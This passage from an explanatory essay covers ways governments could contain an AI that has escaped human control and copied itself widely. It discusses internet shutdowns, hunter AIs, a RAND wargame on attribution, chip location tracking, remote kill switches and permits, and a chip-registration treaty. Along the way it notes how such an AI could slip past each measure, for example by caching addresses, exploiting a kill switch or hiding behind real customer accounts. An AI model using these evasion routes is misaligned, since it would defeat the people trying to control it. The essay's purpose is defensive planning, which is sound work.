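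**A global internet shutdown** would aim to stop the AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do this. One uses the system that networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest networks withdrew this information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of these networks are outside the United States, and their automatic monitoring might reverse the change.

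Another approach uses the domain name system, which turns the name of a website into a numerical address. Twelve organizations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, so the government would have fewer organizations to persuade. If the servers were shut down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies of the records expired. However, an AI could save the numerical addresses in advance and connect without lookups.

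Physically disconnecting the cables would be harder for an AI to get around, but also much harder to do. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though satellites, connections within countries and companies' private cables would still carry some. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer considers it physically impossible in the time available.

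Any of these shutdowns would disrupt payments, emergency services and industrial control systems. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete the copies, and organize the search without the internet.

**Specialized AI.** One of the two kinds of program Vermeer describes is "digital vermin", which would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the hostile AI. They would also slow down everyone else's computers and might be hard to remove afterwards. A built-in kill switch would solve that problem, but the hostile AI might find and use it.

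A "hunter/killer AI" would search for the copies and delete them. Vermeer sees a dilemma, because a program with enough freedom to beat the hostile AI might also escape control, while a closely restricted one might lose. The hunter's operators could give it whole data centers, a large advantage over a hostile AI that had to scavenge for hardware. A tenth of the five largest owners' chips would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, twice Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China.

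Vermeer considers specialized AI that hunts down the copies more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. He also suggests combining the options, for example by sending out the hunters first, while they can still use the network to reach their targets, and then restricting the internet to keep the remaining copies from spreading. His main conclusion is that countries should prepare together before a crisis, because measures that one country improvises alone are dangerous and likely to fail.

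### Whose attack is it?

Countries can cooperate against an AI only if they agree that an AI is the problem. RAND tested this in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times and described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Participants played senior American officials advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped human control.

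The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. If Chinese officials had ordered the attack, the United States might threaten them or retaliate. If nobody had ordered it, the United States would need those same officials to shut down computers in China, and could lose their help if it had retaliated by mistake.

Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario. This is weak evidence about what would work, because the participants were reacting to an imagined crisis whose designers decided how far the agents had spread. There is better evidence that identifying the attacker is difficult. OpenAI was slow to recognize its own agents in the Hugging Face attack, even though it had the records and no foreign government was involved. The participants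 asked for faster analysis of attacks, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan made in advance.

### Checking where chips are and who uses them

Preparation could take advantage of how few companies supply AI hardware. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips that provide most of the world's AI computing power. A chip design takes years to develop, and large numbers of chips need a site with plenty of electricity. If each supplier recorded where its chips went and each cloud company checked its customers, a government could find most large groups of chips within hours.

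The United States has begun to build such a system, to keep advanced chips from China rather than to stop an AI. New rules on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that serves customers in countries not allowed to buy them, as eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* explains. Cloud companies therefore have a reason to find out who their customers are. But these checks, like those at remote-access laboratories, would miss an agent that used a real customer's account.

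On November 30, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software runs on the customer's servers, reads data from the chips without changing anything, and reports to Nvidia. On newer chips, it can confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. It already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Those chips probably provide about one percent of the world's AI computing power, or less.

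Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has developed a way to estimate a chip's location from network delays. The method relies on a physical limit. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so if a chip answers a message from a known server after a time t, its greatest possible distance from that server is:

d = 200,000 × t/2

An answer after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometers. The owner can delay an answer to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it arrive faster than light allows. The check can prove that a chip is near Singapore, for example, but a slow answer proves little. The check also requires a way to confirm that the right chip is answering, rather than another one left behind to answer for it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns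 that location methods can be brittle, that nobody has tested them at scale, and that owners can easily fool those that rely on a chip's own report.

A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congressional leaders cleared it in early December 2026 for inclusion in the annual defense bill, which still had to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The chip industry's American trade association strongly opposes the act and calls the required features "complex, costly, and unproven", according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. GeoComply, which sells location checks, supports it.

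The act has a more basic limitation as a way to stop an AI. It covers exported chips, but most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. The act wouldn't cover the hardware of an AI running on rented American servers.

### Switching chips off from a distance

Locating a chip does not switch it off. Fleet Intelligence cannot disable chips, according to Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed 42 to 0 in March 2026 did not require remote disabling either, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

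Nvidia opposes any such feature, arguing that hackers would find any hidden way into the chip. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying, "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington can turn off, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. In the 1990s, the American government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but gave officials a way to listen in, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

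The danger is greater if the attacker is an AI. If it obtained the means to disable chips, it could turn off the data centers people were using against it, including those running Vermeer's hunters. A government could also abuse the feature by shutting down an ally's hospitals during a trade dispute, or a newspaper's servers before an election.

Some researchers have proposed permits as an alternative to a hidden switch. A chip would work only while it held a digitally signed permit, which its owner would have to renew regularly. If permits lasted 30 days and the issuer stopped renewing them, every chip would stop within 30 days, and after 15 days on average. One-day permits would stop chips faster, but then a fault at the issuer could stop every chip in the world within a day. Owners would know about the permits when they bought the chips, so the system itself wouldn't have to be secret.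 The issuer would still have to protect its signing key, because a thief with the key could keep forbidden chips running. A government that controlled the issuer could also refuse permits to its rivals.

New features also do nothing about chips already in use. The computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows at the same rate and every new chip has the feature from now on, the share of computing power without it after t years is:

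share = 2.5^(−t)

The share falls to 16 percent after two years and about 6 percent after three. But the chips sold through 2025 could still hold more than a million copies of the trillion-weight model until the chips wore out or their owners scrapped them.

### Keeping chips in monitored places

An international agreement could cover old chips as well as new ones. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty under which countries would move AI chips into registered facilities. It would apply to any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing, and people would know in advance which buildings to shut down.

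The threshold is slightly too high to cover the hardware that a single copy needs. Eight H200s have enough memory for the trillion-weight model, but they calculate no faster than eight H100s, so they would count as only half the limit. Limiting memory as well as speed would fix this. Smaller models could still run on hardware below almost any limit that let people keep a gaming computer.

Inspectors would also have to find chips that owners didn't declare. Sales records would help, but the smuggling estimates show how incomplete they can be. Epoch AI could not determine whether journalists and authorities had uncovered a tenth of the smuggled chips or four fifths. The treaty would need both the United States and China, whose governments are arguing about those chips. It would also give whoever ran the registered facilities control over much of the world's computing, so members would want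 a say in any decision to shut one down. Giving them a say would make abuse harder but could delay a shutdown.

Some people would put more effort into protecting the things an AI might attack, which doesn't require finding the copies. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* argues that strong enough defenses would work no matter who controlled the AI, even against open-weight models, which nobody can recall. For example, a hardwired limit on a pump works against every copy, but someone has to install one at every waterworks.
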